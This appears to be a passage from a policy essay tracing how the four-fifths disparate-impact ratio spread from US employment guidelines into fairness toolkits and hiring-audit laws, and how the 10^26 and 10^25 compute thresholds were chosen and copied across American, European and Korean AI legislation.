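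Tests of statistical significance fix only some of this. They can miss serious discrimination when the sample is small and pick up differences that hardly matter when it is very large. If an employer selected 98.5% of one group of 10,000 and 99% of another, the gap would be significant at the usual 5% level, although the ratio would be 0.995. Raghavan and Kim therefore favour looking at both the size of a difference and the likelihood that it arose by chance, as courts often do.

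### From a rule of thumb to a metric

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and four colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They wanted a definition precise enough for an algorithm to work with. In their paper, a dataset has disparate impact if

Pr(yes | minority group) ÷ Pr(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8

where Pr(yes | minority group) is the share of the minority group that receives the favourable decision, and likewise for the majority. The formula looks much like the one in the Guidelines. Watkins and Chen reconstruct the steps needed to get from one to the other and argue that several of them are mistakes.

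The most important change is that the four-fifths ratio, once evidence of disparate impact, became its definition. That definition omits the agencies' exceptions for small numbers and statistical significance, as well as the employer's chance to justify the practice. It also covers any yes-or-no decision, including those outside employment, such as whether to grant a loan or release someone on bail.

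The formula compares two groups, whereas the Guidelines compare each racial or ethnic group separately with the most-selected one. At the hiring rates in the agencies' example, a combined minority group of 300 Black, 100 Hispanic and 100 American Indian applicants would have a hiring rate of 49.2%, which is 0.82 of the white rate. Because that ratio is above four-fifths, it would not show the adverse impact on American Indians.

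Because the 2015 definition compares selection rates with the majority's rather than with those of the most-selected group, it can miss adverse impact on the majority. If an employer hires 60% of minority applicants and 40% of majority applicants, the ratio under the Guidelines is 0.67, which indicates adverse impact on the majority. Under the 2015 definition the ratio is 1.5, which indicates no disparate impact. The two tests also treat a ratio of exactly 0.80 differently. The Hispanic applicants in the agencies' example have that ratio, which would pass under the Guidelines but meet the 2015 definition of disparate impact.

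| Version | Where it applies | What a ratio below 0.8 means | Role of statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1972 | Employee selection | Investigators should look further | A further test if the ratio fails |
| Uniform Guidelines, 1978 | Employee selection by race, sex or ethnic group | Evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions | Can outweigh the ratio in either direction |
| Feldman and colleagues, 2015 | Any yes-or-no decision about two groups | The dataset has disparate impact | None |

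Feldman and colleagues were more careful than this table might suggest. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that Feldman and colleagues described their use of the four-fifths value as a notational convenience, and noticed how awkwardly words like "positive" and "negative" fit decisions about people. Any formula leaves something out, and researchers can't build an algorithm around a judge's discretion. The greater problem was the name, because someone who calculates a quantity called "disparate impact" could easily think they have answered the legal question. Watkins and Chen ask computer scientists to stop using the term for the metric, which seems reasonable, since "selection rate ratio" describes the same calculation without implying a legal conclusion.

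### Toolkits as carriers

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates how a model's decisions differ between groups. Developers can add one to their programs in a few minutes without reading the law behind its measures. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven toolkits, using figures from February 2022, and found that six suggested an 80% threshold.

Some of the documentation went well beyond the Guidelines. The hiring company pymetrics, in its documentation for the toolkit audit-AI, wrongly described 0.80 as a "legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and extended it to uses outside employment. IBM used an equivalent threshold in an AI Fairness 360 tutorial on medical spending. FairPlay AI applied an 80% threshold to mortgages, although the federal fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule.

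Several toolkits accept any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.8, so it no longer matters which group's rate is the numerator. This fixes one defect of the 2015 definition, because the software also flags cases where the majority does worse. But Aequitas, another toolkit, applied the same range to other measures, including false positive rates, so a model could pass its audit if one group's rate was between 80% and 125% of another's. The 1972 drafters did not have such measures in mind. Whether a 20% difference in errors is tolerable in a medical test or a fraud alarm surely depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

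Watkins and Chen say that people had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times. This figure overstates the reach of the 80% threshold, because about 392,000 of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only toolkit in the survey without a suggested threshold. The three other toolkits with download figures account for about 284,000. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, since one developer can download the same software many times.

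Leaving the number out of a tool did not always stop people from using it. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and applied the 80% from AI Fairness 360 instead. This is only one example, but it illustrates compliance convenience, the tendency of developers who need a cutoff to take one that somebody else has published. In the terms used for governments, this is closer to emulation than to learning, since nobody had to find out whether 80% worked well.

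The survey covers what the toolkits offered, not what users did with the results. Watkins and Chen concede that they cannot establish how far the 2015 paper caused the toolkits to adopt the ratio. The paper's influence is at least visible in the many toolkits that include its "disparate impact remover", which alters a dataset so that the ratio no longer indicates a problem.

### When developers aim for 0.8

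An investigator applies the four-fifths rule to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants. A developer can apply it while building a model and change the model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim argue that this turns a check into a target and creates problems that even a better statistical test would not solve.

A learning algorithm normally searches for the model that predicts most accurately on its training data. Researchers have designed algorithms that do this while keeping the ratio at or above four-fifths. Companies in the hiring business more often build a model first and then test it for differences between groups. If they find a significant difference, they remove the data that contribute to it, rebuild the model and test it again, repeating these steps until it passes.

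Companies describe designing a model around the four-fifths ratio as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, and sometimes it probably is. It also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to bring a case, because the model is built to pass the test the company expects a court to use. The developer may never learn why the groups' selection rates differed.

One weakness of the ratio is that it doesn't measure whether the model's predictions are right. A program that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have an expected selection rate of 50% in every group, so it would pass easily but be useless to the employer. A model could also select men and women at the same rate while predicting much less accurately for women, and so recommend the wrong women more often. Henry Chambers, who reviewed the article for the online legal journal Jotwell, wrote that the result could be "lose-lose,"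 with the model still discriminating and the employer making no better hiring decisions.

Developers also have to choose whom to test a model on, because it has no actual applicants yet. Suppose a model selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women in a test dataset, for a ratio of 0.75. If the developer adds ten well-qualified women and the model selects them all, the women's rate rises to 55 out of 110, or 50%, and the ratio rises to 0.83 without any change to the model. A developer can get the same result without meaning to, if the dataset happens to contain unusually well-qualified women. A model that meets the four-fifths threshold with applicants in New York may fall below it in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later.

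The ratio also depends on the cutoff. Most hiring models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a passing score. A company may be able to find a cutoff at which the selection rates are nearly equal even though one group dominates the top of the ranking. If managers then interview people in order of score, the ratio is a poor guide to who gets the job.

For decades, psychologists who design employment tests have applied the four-fifths ratio before the tests are used. Raghavan and Kim do not object to this, because psychologists typically weigh the ratio alongside validity and other evidence when making a judgement. An algorithm that automatically enforces the ratio replaces that judgement with a fixed trade-off. It might, for example, satisfy the rule by relying heavily on where applicants went to college, which the developer would have rejected if asked.

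Developers have an advantage over investigators because their training data usually include outcomes, such as whether each past employee stayed for two years, whereas an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Raghavan and Kim therefore propose that developers also report, before deployment, the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score have similar outcomes regardless of group. All three measures can mislead if the outcomes themselves are biased, since a model trained on unfair performance reviews may predict those reviews very well.

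### The case for a cheap first screen

The selection ratio has an advantage here because it does not use outcomes. If a company discriminated in the past, and its records treat the people it favoured as the best hires, a model that repeats the pattern may pass an accuracy test. The ratio would still show that one group is rarely selected. It can also push developers to look for alternatives. Researchers have found that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ substantially in how they treat groups, so a developer who searches may find a fairer model with little loss of accuracy.

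The four-fifths ratio is also easy to use. An investigator needs only four numbers and no statistical training, and an employer can check its own figures before anyone complains. For an agency with tens of thousands of cases, even a crude way to choose which ones to examine is much better than none. False alarms do relatively little harm if the next step is to look more closely, and under the Guidelines investigators can still pursue cases that the ratio misses.

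This is a good defence of the rule as a trigger, but a weaker one of using 0.8 in software. California's drafters accepted a crude ratio because their staff could not run a significance test. A computer that can calculate the ratio can also run the test almost instantly. And a toolkit user who sees "pass" may not take any next step.

### New York City requires the ratio but no particular result

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, auditors divide each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group, as the federal Guidelines do, but the rules set no minimum ratio.

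An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply with Local Law 144. People can still sue an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.9 if its tool turns out to discriminate. Raghavan and Kim think this is the right approach. If passing an audit gave employers immunity, they would have a reason to pick whatever test data produced the best figures.

The law uses the four-fifths rule's calculation but not its 0.8 minimum, though 0.8 still enters the process. Raghavan and Kim observe that auditing requirements tend to be vague about what an auditor should test, and that some people have turned to the four-fifths rule to fill the gap. Applicants and lawyers who read a published ratio also need something to compare it with, and 0.8 is the obvious candidate. A legal minimum would have made the standard clearer, but it would probably also have encouraged more of the target-chasing that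 Raghavan and Kim describe.

### Outside the United States

European law has a close equivalent of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, but it does not set a ratio. The EU equality directives prohibit apparently neutral practices that put people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a very similar test, so a British employer could lose a case with a ratio of 0.85 or win one with a ratio of 0.75.

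The four-fifths rule is nevertheless spreading into other countries' systems, according to Watkins and Chen, especially because toolkits feature it prominently. They cite a 2020 study of automated hiring systems from a UK perspective but do not say how many foreign vendors or auditors use the rule. The threshold can spread through toolkits without any government adopting it. A developer in London who installs one gets the same suggested threshold as a developer in Chicago, with no warning that British law contains no such number.

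The four-fifths ratio has spread through an unusual kind of de facto diffusion. In Bradford's theory, companies follow a strict foreign rule to gain access to a large market. But a London developer who uses 0.8 may have no American customers, and the threshold may be less strict than British law.

### After the federal retreat

The Trump administration has turned against disparate-impact enforcement, leaving the four-fifths rule with much less federal support. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion to help carry out Executive Order 14281, which rejects much of disparate-impact liability. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. Under the office's reading, employers would only have to show that a practice rationally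 serves a valid business purpose.

The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

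This resembles Raghavan and Kim's worry that employers will aim for the statistic, but those two want better tests, while the Office of Legal Counsel wants much narrower liability. The office also argues that a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that reasoning, a developer who adjusts a hiring model until its racial selection ratio reaches 0.8 might be breaking the law by following the toolkit's recommendation.

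The opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain available. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that employers may be unable to explain why an AI system rejected someone, but disparate-impact law at least tests whether the system measures what the job requires.

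The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review, but the final rule does not appear to have come out by early December. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

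Workers could still sue employers for disparate impact if the Guidelines were withdrawn, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991 and only Congress or the courts can take it out. Employers would lose an officially approved way to validate their tests. The four-fifths rule never had the force of a statute, since the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Judges might or might not continue to find the Guidelines' principles persuasive, but they never relied very heavily on the ratio, so removing it from federal guidance might not change many cases.

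The four-fifths threshold will probably remain in software even if the Guidelines are withdrawn. Developers apply it to mortgages, medical spending and false positive rates, which the Guidelines never governed, so withdrawing them would remove no legal reason to use it. New York City's law also defines the impact ratio itself and does not rely on the federal definition. The 10^26 compute threshold similarly survived after the president revoked the executive order that introduced it. However, the toolkit survey dates from 2022, so it cannot show whether developers have started removing the four-fifths threshold since the administration changed course.

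A lack of data may be a bigger threat to the ratio. The EEOC has separately proposed to end the Guidelines' requirements that employers keep records that can be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity. Lawyers are advising employers to keep collecting the data anyway, in case they need it to defend themselves. If employers stopped, investigators and workers would have no selection rates to test against any threshold.

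## How lawmakers chose and copied the compute thresholds

Both main compute thresholds date from late 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and less than six weeks later the EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25 for the AI Act. Neither government published a calculation showing how it reached its number. Most later American laws and bills use 10^26, and several repeat the order's wording, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

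### A temporary number in an executive order

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of the existing frontier. The same month, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted a simple test for whether a model might turn out to have dangerous capabilities, and suggested 10^26 operations as an example, without arguing that danger begins at that point.

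Executive Order 14110 required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the learned parameters), and how the model had done in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate threshold applied to large computing clusters.

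All these numbers were meant to be temporary. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, 10^26 would apply. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept 10^26 for models. It never finalized the rule, so the temporary figure still applied when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

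The administration never published its reasons for setting the order's threshold at 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was about five times that estimate, and probably above every model that existed. The dates and sizes suggest that officials wanted advance notice of models larger than GPT-4 and chose the next power of ten. This fits the July commitments, which were also about the next generation of models.

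### Why the EU's number is ten times lower

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of all foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for self-regulation instead. The two-tier compromise set light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models with systemic risk, so the negotiators needed a way to decide which models belonged in the second tier.

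The Commission gave a thin reason for choosing 10^25. In its published questions and answers on the deal, it said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. So the negotiators had particular models in mind, and 10^25 was a round number just below their training compute. The Act's recitals don't explain how the number was derived either, and they describe it as an initial threshold that the Commission is expected to adjust as technology changes.

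Both governments were looking at the same few models, but the United States wanted to be told about models that did not exist yet, while the EU wanted to regulate the best existing ones. The tenfold gap between their thresholds therefore doesn't show that they disagreed about how much compute is dangerous.

### California turns a reporting line into a safety law

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, just over three months after the executive order. The final text, which AGORA reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

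A model had to meet both tests, and the cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, which is above the $100 million threshold, so the bill covers the model. At $1 an hour, the same run costs $69 million and the bill does not cover it. A developer could then use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

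SB 1047's compute figure was also provisional. From January 2027, a state agency would have set the threshold by regulation, while the $100 million test would have stayed and risen with inflation. If the agency missed the date, the 10^26 figure would have remained until it acted.

SB 1047 would have imposed duties far beyond the reporting that Biden's order required of companies that exceeded 10^26. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance.

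Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

### A short-lived export control

The Commerce Department reused the 10^26 threshold in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most destinations outside a group of close allies. It exempted models whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a more powerful model.

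The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. By then both federal uses of the number were gone, and 10^26 might well have disappeared from American law.

### The same number with lighter duties

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and both use the same compute threshold. Newsom's complaint about smaller models applies equally to SB 53, and the legislature more or less concedes this. In the findings, in AGORA's copy of the law, it acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this might need further legislation. It also says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies. The findings give reasons for having a threshold but not for setting it at 10^26.

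The changes were mostly to the duties. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no mandatory audit and no ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models. SB 53 also replaces the $100 million cost test with a $500 million revenue test, which determines only whether a frontier developer has the heavier duties.

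SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning either. It counts a model's original training together with later modifications, which could have made a small company a frontier developer for making a minor change to someone else's huge model. The definition of "frontier developer" seems to prevent this, because it covers a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, and a company that uses 10^22 operations to adapt a borrowed model has not used that much.

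In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test, much as SB 1047 had. The act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million, however few operations it used. This rule addressed a gap in the compute threshold, because distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

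Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the two laws' definitions of a frontier model as identical, except that New York covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state and exempts universities doing academic research. If that is right, the amended Act no longer contains the distillation clause.

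New York kept some stricter duties. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start once they reasonably believe one has occurred. Large frontier developers must also register with the state's financial regulator and pay for the program. Companies could therefore apply the same compute test in both states and still need separate procedures for reporting incidents.

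Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers mandated transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If AEI is right, the states have limited the damage a badly placed threshold can do, since the developer of a harmless model above it mainly faces extra paperwork.

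### Back to Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad federal AI bill. Its first title covers frontier AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) came out of the same effort, and they introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

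*The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The number went from a presidential order to state law and then to a federal bill in less than three years. The office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says a developer can fall into the "large" tier with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending. The "very large" tier requires revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending. A young laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in qualifying spending would be large under this bill but not under SB 53, which uses only revenue to classify developers by size.

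HR 9925 would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits (PolicyRisk, *HR 9925*). A revised version, the FRONTIER Act, goes further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) groups it with two other federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before any release.

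If Congress passed a bill like this with a compute threshold, the threshold would help determine which models the government could keep off the market. It would work more like the threshold in SB 1047 than those in the laws now in force, and very differently from one in an order used to request information.

### Europe's smaller numbers

The EU has added further thresholds below 10^25. The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform many different tasks, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rough numeric test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model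 that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used more than 10^23 operations.

The Commission explained 10^23 more fully than 10^25. One of the Act's recitals suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough to count as general-purpose. The Commission regarded 10^23 operations as typical for training a model of that size. By the formula C = 6ND, that implies about 17 trillion tokens, which fits the recital's reference to a large amount of data. An earlier draft of the guidelines used 10^22, which implies about 1.7 trillion tokens. The tenfold increase within three months suggests that even the best-explained threshold depended heavily on judgement.

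Biden's order also used 10^23, as its threshold for biological models, but there is no reason to think the Commission copied it. The American threshold covered specialized models that might help someone design a pathogen, while the European one is meant to exclude specialized models.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

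SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 was close to a third of 10^26, so it nearly agrees with the European one-third rule for a model at California's 10^26 threshold. The two diverge for larger models. If the original model used 3 × 10^26, a company modifying it would become a provider under the European rule at 10^26, while the Californian threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10^25. The European threshold rises with the original model's compute, but a company has to know that figure to apply the rule, and many developers don't publish it.

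### South Korea weighs both numbers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on systems above a compute threshold but leaves the figure to a presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose 10^26 after "considering overseas regulatory trends", according to the press release that accompanied the draft, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The release gives the American figure as its example, and a footnote lists both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. Biden's order had been revoked almost ten months earlier, so the only American law the ministry could cite was California's, which had not yet taken effect.

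The ministry preferred the higher number because it had promised to promote the industry and regulate as little as necessary. Korea hopes to become one of the world's top three AI powers, so it has little reason to burden more of its own developers than California does. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met the threshold, though Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was trained with several times 10^26 operations. The ministry also planned to hold off on fines for at least a year.

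There are conflicting accounts of the final decree. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would adopt it largely as drafted, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) describes a much shorter text that leaves out the announced provisions on safety. The evidence that the decree includes the threshold is stronger. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) checked the entries in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* against the legal texts and recorded a threshold of 10^26 in the decree itself. The US International Trade Administration, which advises American exporters, lists the same threshold.

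Both also report that, besides exceeding 10^26, a system must use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of a broad impact on people's fundamental rights. This makes the Korean threshold weaker than California's trigger or the EU's presumption, because someone must also establish the other two conditions before the duties apply.

Those duties resemble the EU's more than California's, so Korea seems to have combined an American threshold with a European approach to regulating the systems above it. The law firm Baker Botts, in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, describes a draft notice under which developers would identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the government.

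### The thresholds side by side

The table lists the main instruments by date. For the RAISE Act, it shows both the version the legislature first passed and the one the governor signed.

| Instrument | Date | Number | What counts | Cost or revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | Training; no separate rule for fine-tuning | None | Report training plans, security and test results |
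| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | All training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training, or fine-tuning on its own | Over $100 million in computing ($10 million for fine-tuning) | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
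| US export framework | January 2025, dropped May 2025 | 10^26 | Training of models with unpublished weights | None | Obtain a license to export the weights |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | June 2025 | 10^26 | Training, plus models distilled from frontier models | Over $100 million in computing ($5 million for distillation) | Safety protocol, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk |
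| EU guidelines | July 2025 | 10^23; one third of the original for modifiers | Training; a modification on its own | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Training and later modifications | Over $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | December 2025 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Much the same, plus registration and 72-hour reports |
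| South Korea's decree | January 2026 | 10^26, with two other conditions | Cumulative training | None | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July 2026 | 10^26 | Training and major updates | Tiers based on revenue and spending | Model reports; safety framework and audits for large developers |

Seven of the eight American and Korean entries use 10^26 to identify models that need some kind of oversight, but no two of the original drafters attached quite the same duties to that threshold. The eighth, the export framework, used it to control who could obtain a model.

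### Copying or coincidence

The shared wording of the American texts is much stronger evidence of copying than their shared threshold of 10^26. Biden's order applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all contain that phrase word for word. The mention of integer operations suggests copying because developers hardly used them for training, and a drafter starting afresh could easily have left them out, as the EU did.

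SB 1047 copied even more from the executive order. It defined a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second", with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The order uses the same speed, the same capacity and the same unusual word, "transitively", and drafters working separately would not have arrived at all three.

The later American texts copy from California. SB 53 defines a foundation model by its broad training data set, generality of output and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The federal FRONTIER Act lists the same three features in the same order. Both also define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the first five of those words come from SB 1047's definition of a safety protocol. But where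 SB 53's catastrophic risks include "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the federal bill covers assistance that isn't otherwise public and adds cyber weapons.

New York's first version referred to 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", the wording the Commerce Department had used in its unfinished rule of September 2024. New York's lawmakers apparently drew on a later federal text than California's lawmakers had. The amendments then replaced that definition with California's.

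There is no comparable evidence for the EU. Its text refers to the "cumulative amount of computation", leaves out integer operations and uses a different power of ten. The negotiators certainly knew about the American order, which came out during their negotiations, and they may have taken the idea of a compute threshold from the same researchers. But they had a separate reason for the number they chose.

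In Simmons and colleagues' terms, the American chain of copying looks most like emulation. Lawmakers copied the exact number quickly, without waiting for results. Nobody could have learned from the executive order whether 10^26 was a good threshold for safety duties, because it had never been used for that. Ease of compliance also played a part. A developer that has worked out whether California's law covers a model can reuse the answer in New York, and Hochul's amendments made this easier. Korea is the clearest mixed case, because its officials compared two numbers and then took the one that was easier on industry.

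### Who did not copy a number

These examples include only laws with compute thresholds, so they may make such thresholds seem more widespread than they are. Schwab and colleagues provide a check on this by examining twenty jurisdictions they call AI middle powers, which have influence as markets or rule-makers but no frontier developer of their own. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026, and recorded what each one covered and how it defined which models were in scope. The study excluded the United States and China.

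Only the EU and South Korea had a compute threshold. France and Germany apply the EU's threshold as member states but have not written one into their own instruments. Of the other sixteen jurisdictions, thirteen define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, by describing it. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland don't define it. So of the seventeen jurisdictions free to choose their own threshold, only South Korea copied 10^26, and none copied the EU's 10^25.

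This counts against emulation as a general explanation. If governments copied thresholds mainly to look modern, more of these sixteen should have adopted one, since doing so would take almost no effort. Even Chile did not, although a Chilean expert described the government's text for an AI bill as closely modelled on the EU's Act. The bill defines its models in words. Other countries have taken up the Act's list of high-risk uses, but outside Korea, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction that had adopted its separate category for general-purpose models.

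The main reason seems to be that most of these governments don't regulate developers. A compute threshold determines which models their makers must test or report. A country with no frontier developer usually regulates the companies and agencies that use AI, so it doesn't need to know how a model was trained. A financial supervisor writing guidance for banks, for instance, already knows which banks it supervises, and a bank's chatbot can cause the same problems whether its training took 10^24 or 10^26 operations. Four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they had anything to do with AI.

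When governments examine frontier models, they often rely on voluntary access. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests models that companies choose to submit, so it can pick models by judgement. A threshold matters more once a company has a legal duty that it may want to dispute. Only five of the twenty binding instruments in the study define general-purpose AI, whereas nearly half of the guidance documents and strategies do.

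Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile could change this, because they all have bills that would put mandatory duties on developers, and an enforceable duty creates more demand for a clear line. Schwab and colleagues point out that two governments with numeric thresholds can negotiate a common one, whereas it is hard to see what they would adjust if each relied on its own description. The European and Korean thresholds currently differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk in Europe but falls outside the Korean category.

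Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions in their sample deliberately, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the world, and they based their definition of general-purpose AI partly on the EU's. They also used a copied number, SB 53's threshold, to decide which places host a frontier developer. Under that threshold, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere don't qualify. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, they might have had to leave France out, since Epoch AI estimates that one of Mistral's 2024 models used about twice that much training compute.

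### Anthropic proposes the European number

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for US law. If Congress agreed, federal law would use the same threshold as the EU. For nearly three years, American lawmakers had hardly considered any figure except 10^26.

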